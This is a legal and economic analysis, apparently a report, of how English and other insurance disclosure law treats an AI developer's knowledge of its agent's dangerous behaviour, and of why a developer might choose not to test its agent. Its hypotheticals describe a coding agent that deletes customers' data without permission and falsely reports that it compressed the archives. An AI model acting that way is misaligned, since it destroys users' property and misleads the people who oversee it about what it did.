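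### Turning a blind eye

Under section 6(1) of the Act, an individual's knowledge includes matters that he or she suspected and would have known "but for deliberately refraining from confirming them or enquiring about them". The person must both have had a suspicion and have deliberately left it unconfirmed. The section applies to the individuals whose knowledge counts as the company's, so it covers a chief executive who does this but not a junior engineer.

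The *Explanatory Notes* refer to *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest UK court. In May 1990, an engineer's oxyacetylene torch started a fire on the cargo ship *Star Sea*. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the ship's carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. The insurers said that the ship had been unseaworthy when it sailed, because its master was incompetent and its dampers, which shut off the air to a fire, were defective. They also said that the owners had turned a blind eye to both problems. According to Casemine's automated summary of the case, the insurers relied on how the managers had responded to two earlier fires in the fleet.

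The insurers lost. Lord Clyde said that people have blind-eye knowledge only if they at least suspect something they would rather not learn, and refuse to investigate it. The trial judge had not found that anyone whose state of mind counted suspected either problem. Lord Scott compared this kind of knowledge to Nelson putting his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes him as calling it "an amalgam of suspicion" that certain facts may exist and a decision not to try to confirm them.

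Even serious carelessness is therefore not enough. Mr Justice Branson had drawn the same distinction in *The Gloria*, a 1935 case. He thought a shipowner might be responsible for sending an unseaworthy ship to sea if he had reason to believe it was unseaworthy and deliberately avoided an examination that would have confirmed it, but not if he merely failed to take precautions. The suspicion must also be firmly grounded rather than speculative, according to Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019), which describes a later case about dishonesty.

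The two shipping cases were about unseaworthiness, not what a business tells an insurer before buying a policy. But the wording of section 6(1) closely follows the same idea, so a court would probably start from *The Star Sea*.

### Does the duty to search include a duty to test?

Suppose the coding agent deletes data, but nobody at the developer suspects it. A reasonable search of existing information would find nothing, because no log or report records the problem. A two-week evaluation would have revealed it, but the insurer could win only if section 4(6) also required the developer to create new information by running that evaluation.

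The answer is probably no. It has to come from the wording and purpose of the Act, because neither *Delos* nor *Cometsambre* settles the question. In *Delos*, the dispute was about a question that somebody might have asked, and the director already knew the answer. In *Cometsambre*, the company knew about its fires and said nothing.

The Act refers to a search of information "available" to the company, which includes information "held" by the company or by others. Nobody holds the result of a test that was never run, and a search can "reveal" only what already exists. The *Explanatory Notes* support this reading, as they describe companies seeking out information about their business by asking staff and agents.

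Section 6(1) supports this reading. Parliament dealt separately there with people who avoid confirming something, and covered them only if they suspected it. If section 4(6) already covered anything a reasonable test would have shown, an insurer would seldom need to prove that an executive had a suspicion. This argument is not conclusive, because section 6(1) also applies to insurers and to individuals who buy business insurance, but it would be odd for section 4(6) to make the limits Parliament set in section 6(1) irrelevant.

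The purpose of liability insurance is another reason for doubt. Firms buy it partly to protect themselves from their own carelessness. If a developer lost cover for failing to run a test that a careful firm would have run, its policy would be least useful in the negligence cases it was meant to cover. An insurer that wants a test can ask for one before agreeing to the contract.

Section 4(6) requires a search of available information, whatever means the company uses, so it would be a stretch to read it as a general duty to experiment. An insurer might still argue that running a test is one of those means, because the section allows for a search "by making enquiries or by any other means". The insurer might add that the definition of information "includes" what the company and others hold, which suggests that the list is not complete.

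Unlike a shipowner, an AI developer has a file on its servers that determines how its product behaves: the trained model, a set of numbers that governs what the agent does. An insurer could argue that the company therefore already holds the information about any dangerous tendency, and that an evaluation is only a way of reading it. Developers do have the file, and running it may cost very little, but nobody can discover that an agent deletes databases by reading the numbers. The evaluation has to put the agent in a situation, let it act and observe the result, which looks more like crash-testing a car than opening a filing cabinet. The insurer's argument would probably fail, unless tools for inspecting a model's internal workings become good enough to reveal such tendencies without running it.

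Searching and testing will sometimes be hard to tell apart, and a court would have little to guide it. Counting deletion commands in stored logs produces a new number, but it is still a search of existing information. Asking another AI model to read the logs and flag suspicious behaviour is probably a search too. Replaying an old customer request to see whether the agent repeats the mistake looks like a new test.

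Even without a duty to test, a developer may have to disclose that it has not tested. If the chief technology officer knows that nobody has checked whether a coding agent destroys data, the company knows it too, and an underwriter pricing the agent might well want to take that into account. Whether it is material would depend partly on what the market expects, since the Act's examples of what may be material include anything that people in that class of insurance and field of activity generally understand a fair presentation should cover. If AI insurers came to expect evaluation results routinely, a developer without any would find it harder to leave the subject out. It would still not have to run the test, but not having tested would do less to keep the premium down.

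If the insurer asks "Have you tested whether the agent deletes data without permission?", the developer can truthfully answer no, but the insurer can then charge more, exclude the risk or ask for a test. The question also shows what the insurer considers important, so it may justify a more thorough search of logs and reports, but it does not obviously oblige the developer to run new tests.

The result is different if the insurer asks "Does the agent delete data without permission?" and the developer simply answers no. The Act requires a statement of fact to be substantially correct, and makes no exception for a company that did not know its statement was wrong. A developer that hasn't tested for this behaviour therefore has a reason either to test before answering or to say "not as far as we know, but we haven't tested for it".

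### Six hard cases

Suppose an engineer runs an evaluation, sees the agent delete data, saves the report on the team's server and tells nobody senior. The company does not actually know about the result, because the engineer is not part of senior management and has nothing to do with the insurance. But it almost certainly ought to know, because a reasonable search before renewal would include asking the evaluation team what it had found. If nobody asks, the company breaches its disclosure duty even if every executive acts honestly.

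The result is less certain if the finance director does ask and the engineer denies finding anything, a situation the Court of Appeal left undecided in *Delos*. The developer has the better argument, given what the Law Commission recommended about information withheld through fraud or negligence. Its position would be weaker if the report was also in a shared folder that anyone could have opened.

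An agent's logs are a harder case. Suppose a developer has stored logs of two million customer sessions, three of which show unauthorised deletions, and nobody has read any of them. The company plainly holds this information. But at three minutes each, reading all the logs would take 100,000 hours, or roughly 60 people working for a year, and a court would hardly expect a reasonable search to go that far. A script that looks for deletion commands, though, might find the same three sessions in an afternoon.

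The developer probably ought to know what a quick and obvious search of its logs would reveal, but not what it could find only through a long investigation. We can be moderately confident of this at best, because what counts as a "reasonable" search depends on the tools available and on what similar firms do. As AI tools make logs easier to read, what a developer ought to know will probably grow. A developer could limit this by deleting its logs after 30 days, leaving less to search. The Act does not require a company to keep records for its insurer's benefit, but an executive who shortened the period because they suspected a problem with the agent might have turned a blind eye.

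Suppose two engineers tell the chief executive that the agent has twice tried to delete files it had no reason to touch. She cancels the evaluation that would have settled the matter, and writes to a colleague that she doesn't want an answer before the renewal. This is a very clear example of blind-eye knowledge. Postponing the evaluation until the week after renewal would not help her either, because the insurer is entitled to a fair presentation before the contract begins.

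In practice, executives seldom write such emails. If the executive says she cancelled the evaluation to save money, the insurer has to persuade the court otherwise. She may also have had a good reason to delay it, such as a fear that the test environment wasn't secure. Section 6(1) requires only that she deliberately refrained from confirming her suspicion, so on a literal reading even a delay for safety would count. The *Explanatory Notes* describe a narrower case, in which a person fails to enquire "in case it results in the confirmation of a suspicion". A court would probably accept a genuine safety reason, but this is uncertain. The developer can avoid the dispute by telling the insurer about the suspicion and the delay.

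The insurer must also show that she would have known the truth if she had not held back, which is hard when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent deletes data in one of every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a deletion, so the insurer could not easily show that she would have learned of the problem from the cancelled test. With 10,000 runs, the chance would have been about 63 per cent. That might be enough, since English civil courts ask what is more likely than not, but a judge might be reluctant to decide the question on arithmetic alone.

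But the insurer may not need section 6(1), because the chief executive already has actual knowledge that the agent has twice tried to delete files. The company probably has to disclose those attempts whether or not they are a sign of something worse, even if she cancels the test and never finds out.

A firm that never thought of the test is in a much safer position. If nobody at the developer had considered that the agent might delete data and then hide it, nobody had a suspicion to leave unconfirmed, so the developer almost certainly had no blind-eye knowledge. If its records contained nothing about the risk either, it has probably made a fair presentation, and its policy should cover the claim in the ordinary way. For the reasons above, the developer probably had no duty to test, but the law on this is not settled.

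General awareness that AI agents sometimes do destructive things should not change this, because a court would probably regard it as speculation about the particular agent. But if a deployer builds its product on a model whose system card reports unauthorised deletions, its executives may have a specific reason to suspect that their product will do the same.

An outside evaluator may have the report. If the developer commissioned the evaluation and has a right to see the results, the report is almost certainly available to it, and a reasonable search would include asking for a copy. If a government institute or an academic group tested the agent on its own initiative and kept the results confidential, the developer probably has no duty to disclose them. Cases between these two are harder. For example, a contract might have the evaluator report only "pass" or "fail" unless the developer asks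 for more. The details are probably still available to the developer, since it can get them by asking. An executive who chose this arrangement to avoid learning the details of a suspected problem would also risk a finding of blind-eye knowledge.

Finally, a developer that expects a lawsuit might ask its solicitors to commission the evaluation, hoping that legal professional privilege will protect the report. Privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers, and some documents made for litigation, so the insurer's lawyers may be unable to obtain the report in court. The developer may still have had a duty, before buying the policy, to tell the insurer what the evaluation found.

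The Act does not mention privilege, so privilege is not among its exceptions to the duty of disclosure. But English courts are slow to read a statute as taking privilege away. A court could respect both the duty and the privilege by separating the facts from the document. If the chief executive learns from the report that the agent deletes data, the developer knows this and probably has to disclose it, but it can describe the behaviour without handing over the report or its lawyers' advice. Leaving the report with the solicitors would probably not help the developer avoid disclosure, since they hold it on the developer's behalf and it can ask to see it.

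*The Star Sea* also involved a privileged report, but it is little help to a developer. The insurers complained that the owners had withheld the report during the lawsuit over the ship's loss. Lord Clyde held that a policyholder has no duty to disclose its case fully at that stage, because the insurer can obtain evidence through the court's procedures. He contrasted this with the time before the contract, when an insurer relies heavily on the applicant's openness. His reasoning suggests that the developer should disclose the underlying facts, but the court did not decide how privilege affects a fair presentation. The question is hardest for a lawyer's opinion that the developer would lose if a customer sued. An underwriter would very much want to see that opinion, but privilege exists to protect such advice, so the developer has a good argument for withholding it.

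### What the law covers and what it leaves open

A developer might keep a dangerous behaviour from its insurer in four ways, and these rules are strictest when somebody has already run the test.

| Conduct | Likely position under the Act | What the insurer would have trouble proving |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declines to test | No breach on that ground, unless someone whose knowledge counts suspected the behaviour and deliberately left it unconfirmed | That there was a specific suspicion, and that the test would have confirmed it |
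| It tests but keeps no records | A breach if senior managers know the result, or if questioning the staff would have revealed it | That the test took place and what it showed |
| It keeps the result from senior managers and the people who buy its insurance | Usually a breach, because a reasonable search includes asking the evaluation team | What the team would have said if someone had asked |
| It conceals a result that its finance director knows | A breach, probably a deliberate one | That the finance director knew |

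All four rows cover cases where the behaviour is material and the insurer would have acted differently if it had known. Failing to disclose the lack of testing may be a separate breach if the insurer can show that a prudent underwriter would have cared.

Missing records give a developer no legal defence, because section 4(6) covers what people know as well as what they have written down. But they make a breach harder to prove, since two years later the engineers may have forgotten the test or moved to another company.

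Under the blind-eye rule, an executive can safely refuse to look into a risk only if they have not heard a specific worry about it. A company might therefore try to stop worries from reaching its executives, for example by ending the meetings at which engineers propose new evaluations. The duty to search limits what the company could gain from this, because an engineer's worry is information the company holds, and a reasonable search might reveal it. But if the engineers also stop looking for new ways the agent could fail, they will have no specific worry to report, and neither the duty to search nor the blind-eye rule is likely to help the insurer.

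## Application answers, knowledge exclusions and notice of problems

A developer whose engineers have stopped looking for failures may have nothing to volunteer to its insurer. But it still has to complete an application form, on which the insurer can ask about things nobody at the developer has checked.

### Silence and false answers

Failing to mention something is a different breach from saying something false. In a 1940 case about car insurance, the Scottish judge Lord Normand explained that an applicant who answers "no" when asked whether any driver has a conviction is directly stating that none has. An applicant who isn't asked and doesn't mention a conviction has at most failed to disclose it. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart quote this passage in a 2012 consultation paper and add that insurers usually allege both breaches where they can.

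Ignorance can excuse a failure to disclose, but not a false statement of fact. The consultation paper describes liability for false statements as strict under the 1906 Act, and the *Insurance Act 2015* keeps the same distinction. A statement counts as substantially correct if a prudent insurer would not consider the difference between it and the truth material. A developer that reports 10,000 clean test runs when it did 9,800 is probably safe, but not if one of those runs ended in a deletion.

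In England, a fraudulent statement also exposes a company to a claim for damages from its insurer. According to the paper, the accepted view is that an insurer cannot claim damages for silence, even if it was deliberate.

Insurers can take advantage of these rules. Simmons & Simmons' *A Year In Insurance Law 2025* (2026) suggests that, after *Delos*, insurers obtain positive statements about the matters they care about, because the company's knowledge is then largely irrelevant. An AI insurer that did this could rely on a developer's "no" to a question about data deletions, regardless of who at the developer knew about them.

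A narrow question can reduce what an applicant has to disclose. An insurer that asks about claims in the last five years normally gives up its right to be told about older ones. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, the proposal form asked whether the business, or any partners, directors or family members involved in it, had been insolvent. The High Court read this as covering only people currently involved, so the business could answer "no" and leave out the insolvency of people who had left. If an AI insurer asks only whether "your current model" has deleted data in testing, a developer might be free to leave out what it has seen in the version it plans to release in March.

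### When an honest belief is enough

The leading case on the good-faith rule for statements of belief is *Economides v Commercial Union Assurance Co Plc* (1998), which the Court of Appeal decided in 1997. Mr Economides had already insured the contents of his flat when his parents moved in with him in 1990, bringing jewellery and silverware from Cyprus. At his father's suggestion, he raised the sum insured to £16,000 at the next renewal and told the insurer that he believed this was the full value. Nine months later, burglars took property worth about £31,000, according to Casemine's summary of the case. The contents had been worth about £40,000 in total.

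The insurer refused to pay, arguing that Mr Economides had needed reasonable grounds for his figure. The Court of Appeal disagreed because, under the 1906 Act, a statement of belief was true if the applicant made it in good faith. Mr Economides had relied on his father, a retired senior police officer, and did not have to get a professional valuation. He recovered only £7,815.38 plus interest because the policy capped valuables at a third of the sum insured.

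On this reasoning, an uninformed belief may be safer for a developer than an informed one. Suppose a developer writes, "We believe that the agent does not delete data without permission." If it has never tested for this and nobody has reported a problem, the belief may well be honest, in which case the answer is acceptable even if it is wrong. A developer that has seen the agent delete data without permission cannot honestly give that answer.

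*Economides* concerned a private individual, who had to disclose only what he actually knew, but a business must also disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed. An honest belief therefore does not excuse a finance director who never asked the evaluation team. One of the judges in *Economides* also observed that a lack of reasonable grounds for a belief might suggest that the applicant did not hold it in good faith.

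Adding "we believe" does not always turn a company's statement of fact into a statement of belief. According to a 2014 report by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, courts are heavily influenced by whether the policyholder knew, or should have known, about the matter. In two nineteenth-century cases, courts treated statements about the position of ships as statements of belief because the broker could not have known where the ships were. In a more recent case, the court treated a statement about fire hydrants as one of fact, even though it began "we have been informed", because the insured should have known whether the hydrants existed.

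The same approach can help an honest company, which makes liability for false answers less strict than it sounds. The report gives the example of a business that says none of its employees has a criminal conviction, when one of them has lied about a foreign conviction. No reasonable search would have revealed it, so good faith may be enough, even though the answer looks like a statement of fact.

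An untested agent falls between the ship and hydrant cases. The developer built the agent and could run it to find out what it does, whereas a broker in London could not observe a ship at sea. But a reasonable search probably does not include running new tests, and a deletion that happens once in 10,000 runs is much harder to find than a hydrant. A court would probably treat a flat "no" as a statement of fact, because the developer was best placed to check and could have qualified its answer, though this is uncertain.

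Commercial courts can also find that a statement of belief implies a statement of fact. Pinsent Masons' *Michel Kamidian v Anthony Wareham Holt and others* describes a 2008 case about an egg clock that its owner attributed to Fabergé. He insured it for $2.5 million and lent it to an exhibition, where it was damaged. The judge found that Fabergé had not made it. He accepted that without documents, the origin of a century-old object could only be a matter of opinion. But he thought it unlikely that insurers in the professional art market would agree a value based on a belief that might have no grounds. He therefore held that the presentation implied as fact that the art world generally accepted the clock as a Fabergé, which was untrue. An insurer might similarly argue that when a company full of machine-learning engineers writes "we believe the agent is safe", it implies that it has some evidence.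 If a court agreed, a developer that had never tested the agent would have made a false statement of fact.

Statements about a company's plans carry a similar danger. In *Limit No. 2 Limited v AXA Versicherung AG*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2008, a broker seeking reinsurance for some Lloyd's syndicates wrote on a fax cover sheet that they would not normally insure the construction of oil rigs unless the customer bore at least the first £500,000 of a loss. The syndicates' underwriter had never seen the sentence and no longer intended to insist on that figure. Nobody alleged bad faith, but the court held that a statement of intention is a statement of fact about a present state of mind, and that the reinsurers could avoid the 1996 contract. An AI developer could lose its cover in the same way if its broker writes "the company tests every release for destructive behaviour" after its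 engineers have quietly dropped the practice.

### New York, California, Germany and France

Other legal systems require applicants to volunteer less than English law does, and insurers there depend more on their questions.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law covers false statements, not silence. A false statement is material only if the insurer would have refused "such contract" had it known the truth. In *Mutual Benefit Life v JMR Electronics* (1988), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a man who said on his life insurance application that he did not smoke. The court let the insurer rescind the policy even though it would have covered him at a smoker's premium, so New York has no equivalent of the proportionate reduction in the English Act. Outside marine insurance, New York courts generally do not expect applicants to volunteer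 information nobody asked for, unless the silence amounts to fraud.

Section 332 of California's Insurance Code requires each party to disclose, in good faith, the material facts it knows and the other has no means of finding out. Section 331 lets an insurer rescind the policy for concealment, even if it was unintentional. But under section 339, neither party has to disclose its own judgement, even when asked. A firm might therefore not have to disclose an engineer's opinion that its AI agent is unsafe, but it would have to disclose the test results behind that opinion.

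Section 19 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act (*Versicherungsvertragsgesetz*, or VVG) limits the duty of disclosure to circumstances the applicant knows and the insurer has asked about in text form. An honest but wrong answer about something the applicant did not know is therefore not a breach. In France, article L113-2 of the Insurance Code requires the applicant to answer the insurer's questions accurately. An intentionally false answer can make the contract void under article L113-8, while an honest mistake leads to a reduced payment under article L113-9.

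| System | Must the applicant volunteer information? | Does "ought to know" count? | Value of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Yes | Yes, up to a reasonable search | Moderate. It protects a silent company that had no suspicions and nothing on file, but gives little protection for a flat wrong answer |
| New York | Generally no | Generally no | High if the insurer does not ask, low if the company gives a flat wrong answer |
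| California | Yes, if it knows the fact | Generally no | High for silence, low for a flat wrong answer |
| Germany | No, only answer questions put in text form | No | High, for answers as well as silence |
| France | No, only answer questions | No duty to search | Moderate, because an honest wrong answer can still reduce the payment |

An English developer that fails to look through its own test reports runs a greater risk of breaching its disclosure duty than a German developer that does the same. But an insurer in any of these countries can ask which dangerous behaviours the developer has tested for, and when. The developer always knows the answer, so it gains nothing from ignorance about the agent.

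### *Travelers v International Control Services*

A US case from 2022 shows how quickly a company can lose its cover over a wrong answer. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance that March. The application asked about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. According to JD Supra (2022), ICS's chief executive signed a separate form stating that the company required MFA for web-based email, remote access, and administrators' access to its servers, backups and network equipment. Cover began on 4 April. Reed Smith (2022) gives the limit as $1 million.

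In May, hackers broke into an ICS server and infected it with ransomware. Travelers investigated and filed a complaint in federal court on 6 July. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers alleged ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall", which left the server without it. ICS had disclosed a December 2020 ransomware attack to Travelers and said that it had since improved its security. Travelers said that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth about MFA, and it refunded the premium. In the complaint, quoted in H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy and declare that it owed nothing for the attack or any other loss.

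No judge decided whether the answers were false, because ICS agreed within two months to void the policy. On 26 August the two sides asked the court to declare it "null and void, from its inception", with each paying its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered the order four days later (Bortnick and Meer, *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*).

The complaint alleged concealment as well as incorrect statements, but Travelers may not have needed to prove that ICS lied. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that US law generally allows rescission for unintentional misstatements too. The misstatement must be material to the risk but need not relate to the claim. A developer that wrongly denied having deleted any data could therefore lose its cover for an unrelated privacy claim.

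A settled case about a $1 million policy is a weak precedent. MFA is also easier to check than an agent's behaviour, because an IT manager can look at the settings, whereas no number of clean test runs can prove that an agent never deletes data. The case still gives applicants a reason to investigate. Bortnick and Meer advise companies to be ready to support their answers with evidence. They suggest starting the application process with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems.

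### What AI underwriters ask for

Insurers' application questions have begun to cover AI. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the interviewer tells David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, that underwriters now request records of bias tests, rules on when a human must approve an AI system's actions, model cards (documents describing a model's uses and limits) and evaluation results. Halbreich does not dispute this, but neither of them says how many insurers do it. The Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collect little data on their customers' AI, which suggests that the practice is far from universal.

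An insurer may use these documents to contest a claim as well as to set a price. A US policy often incorporates the application by reference, which makes the answers part of the contract. The insurer may then argue that an answer is a warranty, a promise that has to be true for cover to apply. Suppose the developer attached a model card stating that a human approves every deletion, and a customer later finds that the approval step can be switched off. The insurer could refuse a resulting claim because of that statement, even though an engineer wrote it for a different audience.

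Under section 9 of the 2015 Act, an insurer in England cannot turn an applicant's answers into warranties through a general clause declaring them the basis of the contract. It can still write a specific promise into the policy. In *Lonham v Scotbeef*, which Simmons & Simmons summarise, the policy required the insured to trade continuously on standard terms that the insurer had approved. The Court of Appeal held in 2025 that the insurer owed nothing for the claim because the insured had not done so. The court treated the requirement as a warranty about the future, so the rules on fair presentation did not apply to it.

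A policy could similarly require the developer to run a deletion evaluation on every new version before release. If the developer skipped the evaluation for its June version and the agent deleted a customer's data in July, the insurer could refuse to pay. Cover would resume once the developer remedied the breach. If a libel claim arrived in July instead, section 11 of the Act might oblige the insurer to pay, because skipping the evaluation could not have made that loss more likely.

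Halbreich, by contrast, advises policyholders to add requirements of knowledge or intent, so that an innocent misstatement does not defeat a claim. He thinks a risk manager can more easily vouch for a company's policies than for whether its staff follow them, and that the company should try to limit the risk manager's statement to what he or she personally knows. This sensibly protects someone who cannot monitor every product team, but it also restores some of the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer could keep its answers true by keeping test results from the risk manager. One partial remedy Halbreich mentions is to include with the statement an account of how problems are reported to the risk manager. He also suggests starting several months before renewal and asking each team about its current products and those it plans to test or release in the coming year.

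### Findings that arrive later

A developer may answer every question truthfully and then discover a problem during the policy year. Unless the policy says otherwise, an English developer can wait until renewal to disclose it. But if it ticks a box at renewal saying "no change since last year", it repeats last year's answers as though they were new. For example, a "no" to a question about data deletions that was true in January 2026 may be false by January 2027.

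A discovery can disadvantage a developer sooner under French and German law. Article L113-2 requires a French policyholder to report new circumstances that increase the risk and make its earlier answers inaccurate, within 15 days of learning of them. Section 23 of the German Act also requires policyholders to report increases in risk during the contract. A developer could argue that an evaluation reveals an existing danger rather than creating a new one, but this argument is much weaker if it has changed the agent since the policy began.

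Policies also contain terms that remove cover because of what the insured knew. The most important for a developer is the prior-knowledge exclusion, which is common in claims-made policies. It typically excludes claims arising from anything the insured knew, before a stated date, might lead to a claim. Some versions also exclude claims arising from anything a reasonable person would have foreseen might lead to one. For a breach of the duty of fair presentation, the insurer must show that it would have acted differently, and the payment may only be reduced in proportion. The exclusion requires no such proof and removes cover for the whole claim. Even full disclosure may not help, because the exclusion depends on what the developer knew, regardless of what it told the insurer.

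The stated date determines which problems are excluded. If it is the day the developer first bought cover from that insurer, the exclusion does not apply to a problem discovered three years later. A developer that moves to a new insurer will probably get a new date, and the exclusion then applies to everything it has learned in the meantime. Developers therefore have a particularly strong reason to avoid an evaluation shortly before changing insurer.

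General liability policies in the United States usually exclude injury or damage that the insured "expected or intended". A warning can bring later damage within this exclusion, as it did in *City of Carter Lake v Aetna* (1979), where sewage from an Iowa city's system backed up repeatedly into a house. A federal appeals court held that the city's insurer had to cover the first backup but not the later ones, because by then the city knew about the fault and how likely it was to happen again.

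The standard US form does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so this exclusion would seldom matter for deleted files. It could matter if a developer released an agent to run warehouse machinery after an evaluation showed that it sometimes overrides the emergency stop. The National Law Review warns that insurers may argue that an injury was not an accident if the company deployed the AI deliberately, and a bad test result would help them argue this. But the argument should not succeed merely because some injuries were statistically likely. Car makers know that some of their cars will crash, and they still buy liability insurance. A developer is more likely to lose coverage if it knows that a specific fault will probably recur and does nothing about it, as in *Carter Lake*.

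The known-loss rule prevents anyone from insuring against a loss that has already happened or is certain to happen. It should seldom bar cover for a developer that has only a test result. In *Montrose Chemical v Admiral* (1995), the California Supreme Court held that a company could have liability cover for pollution even though the government had named it as potentially responsible before the policy began, because its legal liability was still uncertain. A developer whose agent has deleted dummy files in a test is much less certain to be liable.

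### Reporting a problem while the policy is running

Under most claims-made policies, the policyholder can report a problem before anyone has claimed, which lawyers call notification of circumstances. If a claim follows, the insurer treats it as made in the policy year of the report, even if it arrives after that policy has expired. This can give a developer a reason to look for problems, because, as Simmons & Simmons put it, an insured generally cannot notify "that which it does not know".

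A policy's wording determines what the developer can report, and when. The policy in *Ahmed v White & Company*, a 2025 case about investment advice, covered circumstances "reasonably expected to give rise to a Claim". A test failure that had affected no customers might not meet that standard, but could qualify under a policy that covered anything that "may" lead to a claim.

In *Euro Pools*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a policyholder can give a "hornet's nest" notification, which reports a problem whose scale and consequences are still unknown. But a later claim falls under the notification only if it was caused by what the policyholder reported. In *Ahmed*, the court held that letters mentioning claims by particular investors did not extend to a wider problem with the advice. A developer should therefore name the customer whose data it has found missing, describe the agent's behaviour,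 and say that other customers may be affected.

Reporting a problem late can be as bad as not reporting it. In *Makin v Protec Security Group and QBE*, the policy gave the security company at most 30 days to notify its insurer of matters that might lead to a claim. The company missed the deadline, and the injured claimant could not recover from the insurer. A clause like this makes a finding more useful, and also more urgent because the 30 days begin when the company learns of the problem.

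The coding agent's developer might have a claims-made policy that runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026 and does not mention AI. The policy requires notice within 30 days of any circumstance likely to lead to a claim, and the developer bears the first £100,000 of each loss. On 9 November, an evaluation shows that when a disk is nearly full, the agent deletes old archives and reports that it has compressed them. The logs show that it has done this to 12 customers since September. On 16 November, the developer notifies the insurer of the behaviour, the affected version, the dates and the 12 customers, and says there may be others. It also turns the feature off and warns the customers. In March 2027, one of them cannot rebuild its archive and claims £3 million. The insurer treats the claim as made in 2026 and pays £2.9 million.

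The result is very different if the developer turns the feature off but does not mention the deletions to the insurer until 20 December, when it sends in the form for the 1 January renewal. The insurer offers a new policy that excludes claims from the deleted archives. When the customer claims in March, the 2026 policy has expired without a claim or a valid notice, and the 2027 policy does not cover the loss. The developer might argue that the renewal form was a notice under the old policy, but the 30-day notice period ended on 9 December. It has to pay the £3 million itself, although it told the insurer everything. If it had left the deletions off the form, the prior-knowledge exclusion would probably have removed the cover anyway, and the developer would also have breached the duty of fair presentation.

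A developer that never ran the evaluation may do just as well as the one that gave notice. If a reasonable search of its logs would not have revealed the deletions, it renews without knowing about them, and the claim falls under the 2027 policy as usual. This helps the developer only if that policy still covers AI.

| What the developer did | Payment if the 2027 policy covers AI | Payment if the 2027 policy excludes AI |
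|---|---|---|
| Never ran the evaluation | £2.9 million, from the 2027 policy | Nothing |
| Ran it and gave notice in November | £2.9 million, from the 2026 policy | £2.9 million, from the 2026 policy |
| Ran it and waited for the renewal | Nothing | Nothing |

If the developer can rely on renewing the same cover, notifying the insurer removes much of the penalty for finding a problem but does not leave the developer better off than if it had never looked. The developer may be worse off, because the insurer will probably raise the premium after reading the notice. Testing gives the developer an advantage when its AI cover is about to end. If its insurer warns in October that next year's policy will exclude AI, the developer has a strong reason to search for existing problems before the end of December, because that is its last chance to bring them under a policy that covers them. Insurers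 are now adding such exclusions, so some developers will be in this position.

A developer that finishes an evaluation in early autumn has time to investigate the result and write a proper notice, whereas one that finishes on 30 December may have to disclose a failure it cannot yet explain, with only a day to report it under the old policy.

Notifying the insurer mainly protects a developer against harm that its product has already done. If the developer keeps the archive feature running after 16 November and more customers lose data in February, the insurer will probably say that those losses arose from the decision to continue, not from the problem in the notice. A bad test result on an unreleased model gives the developer nothing to notify, because the model has not harmed any customers, but the developer may still have to disclose the result at renewal.

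## When staying ignorant is cheaper than testing

In the archive example, the developer that never ran the evaluation could recover as much from its insurer as the one that ran it and gave prompt notice. A developer that expects this has a financial reason not to test. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how the insurer responds to test results and repairs.

### What counts as strategic ignorance

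Strategic ignorance means choosing not to obtain information because having it would be disadvantageous. Skipping a test because of its price doesn't count. A useful check is whether the developer would have run the evaluation if it could have kept the result to itself. If it would have, and declined only because it would have to tell its insurer, its ignorance is strategic.

Concealing a finding differs from avoiding a test, because the firm already has the finding. Trout and colleagues describe firms in cyber insurance that hide the findings of forensic investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A firm is honestly ignorant if it never thought of the test. It may also consider a test and sensibly decide against it, for example if the evaluation costs £1.5 million and can save only £1 million. That decision would make sense even for a firm with no insurer.

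Information normally can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can ignore it. A disclosure duty removes that option, so a bad test result can leave the developer worse off than no result.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the coding agent has a dangerous behaviour, such as deleting customers' data and hiding the deletion. Losses will average £10 million a year if it does and £1 million if it doesn't. An evaluation costs £100,000 and is always accurate. A repair costs £2 million and reduces the average loss from a dangerous agent to £3 million a year.

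The developer insures all its losses, and its customers would not let it go without cover. Insurers add no margin, so they break even by charging the loss they expect. For an untested agent, the premium in millions of pounds is:

(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.8

If the developer tests the agent and discloses the result, it has an 80 per cent chance of paying a £1 million premium. It has a 20 per cent chance of paying £2 million for the repair and a £3 million premium. Its average cost, including the evaluation, is:

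0.1 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.9

Testing therefore saves £900,000 on average. But this assumes that the insurer trusts both clean results and repairs. An insurer that ignores clean results will keep charging £2.8 million for an agent that has passed. An insurer that ignores repairs will charge £10 million for a dangerous agent whether or not the developer has fixed it, so the developer will not spend £2 million on the repair.

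| What the insurer gives credit for | Cost after a clean result | Cost after a bad result | Average cost, including the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean results and repairs | £1 million | £5 million | £1.9 million |
| Clean results only | £1 million | £10 million | £2.9 million |
| Repairs only | £2.8 million | £5 million | £3.34 million |
| Neither | £2.8 million | £10 million | £4.34 million |

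Testing is cheaper for the developer than staying ignorant, which costs £2.8 million, only if the insurer gives credit for more than clean results. Otherwise, the premium averages £2.8 million with or without the test, and the developer spends £100,000 on an evaluation that doesn't lower it.

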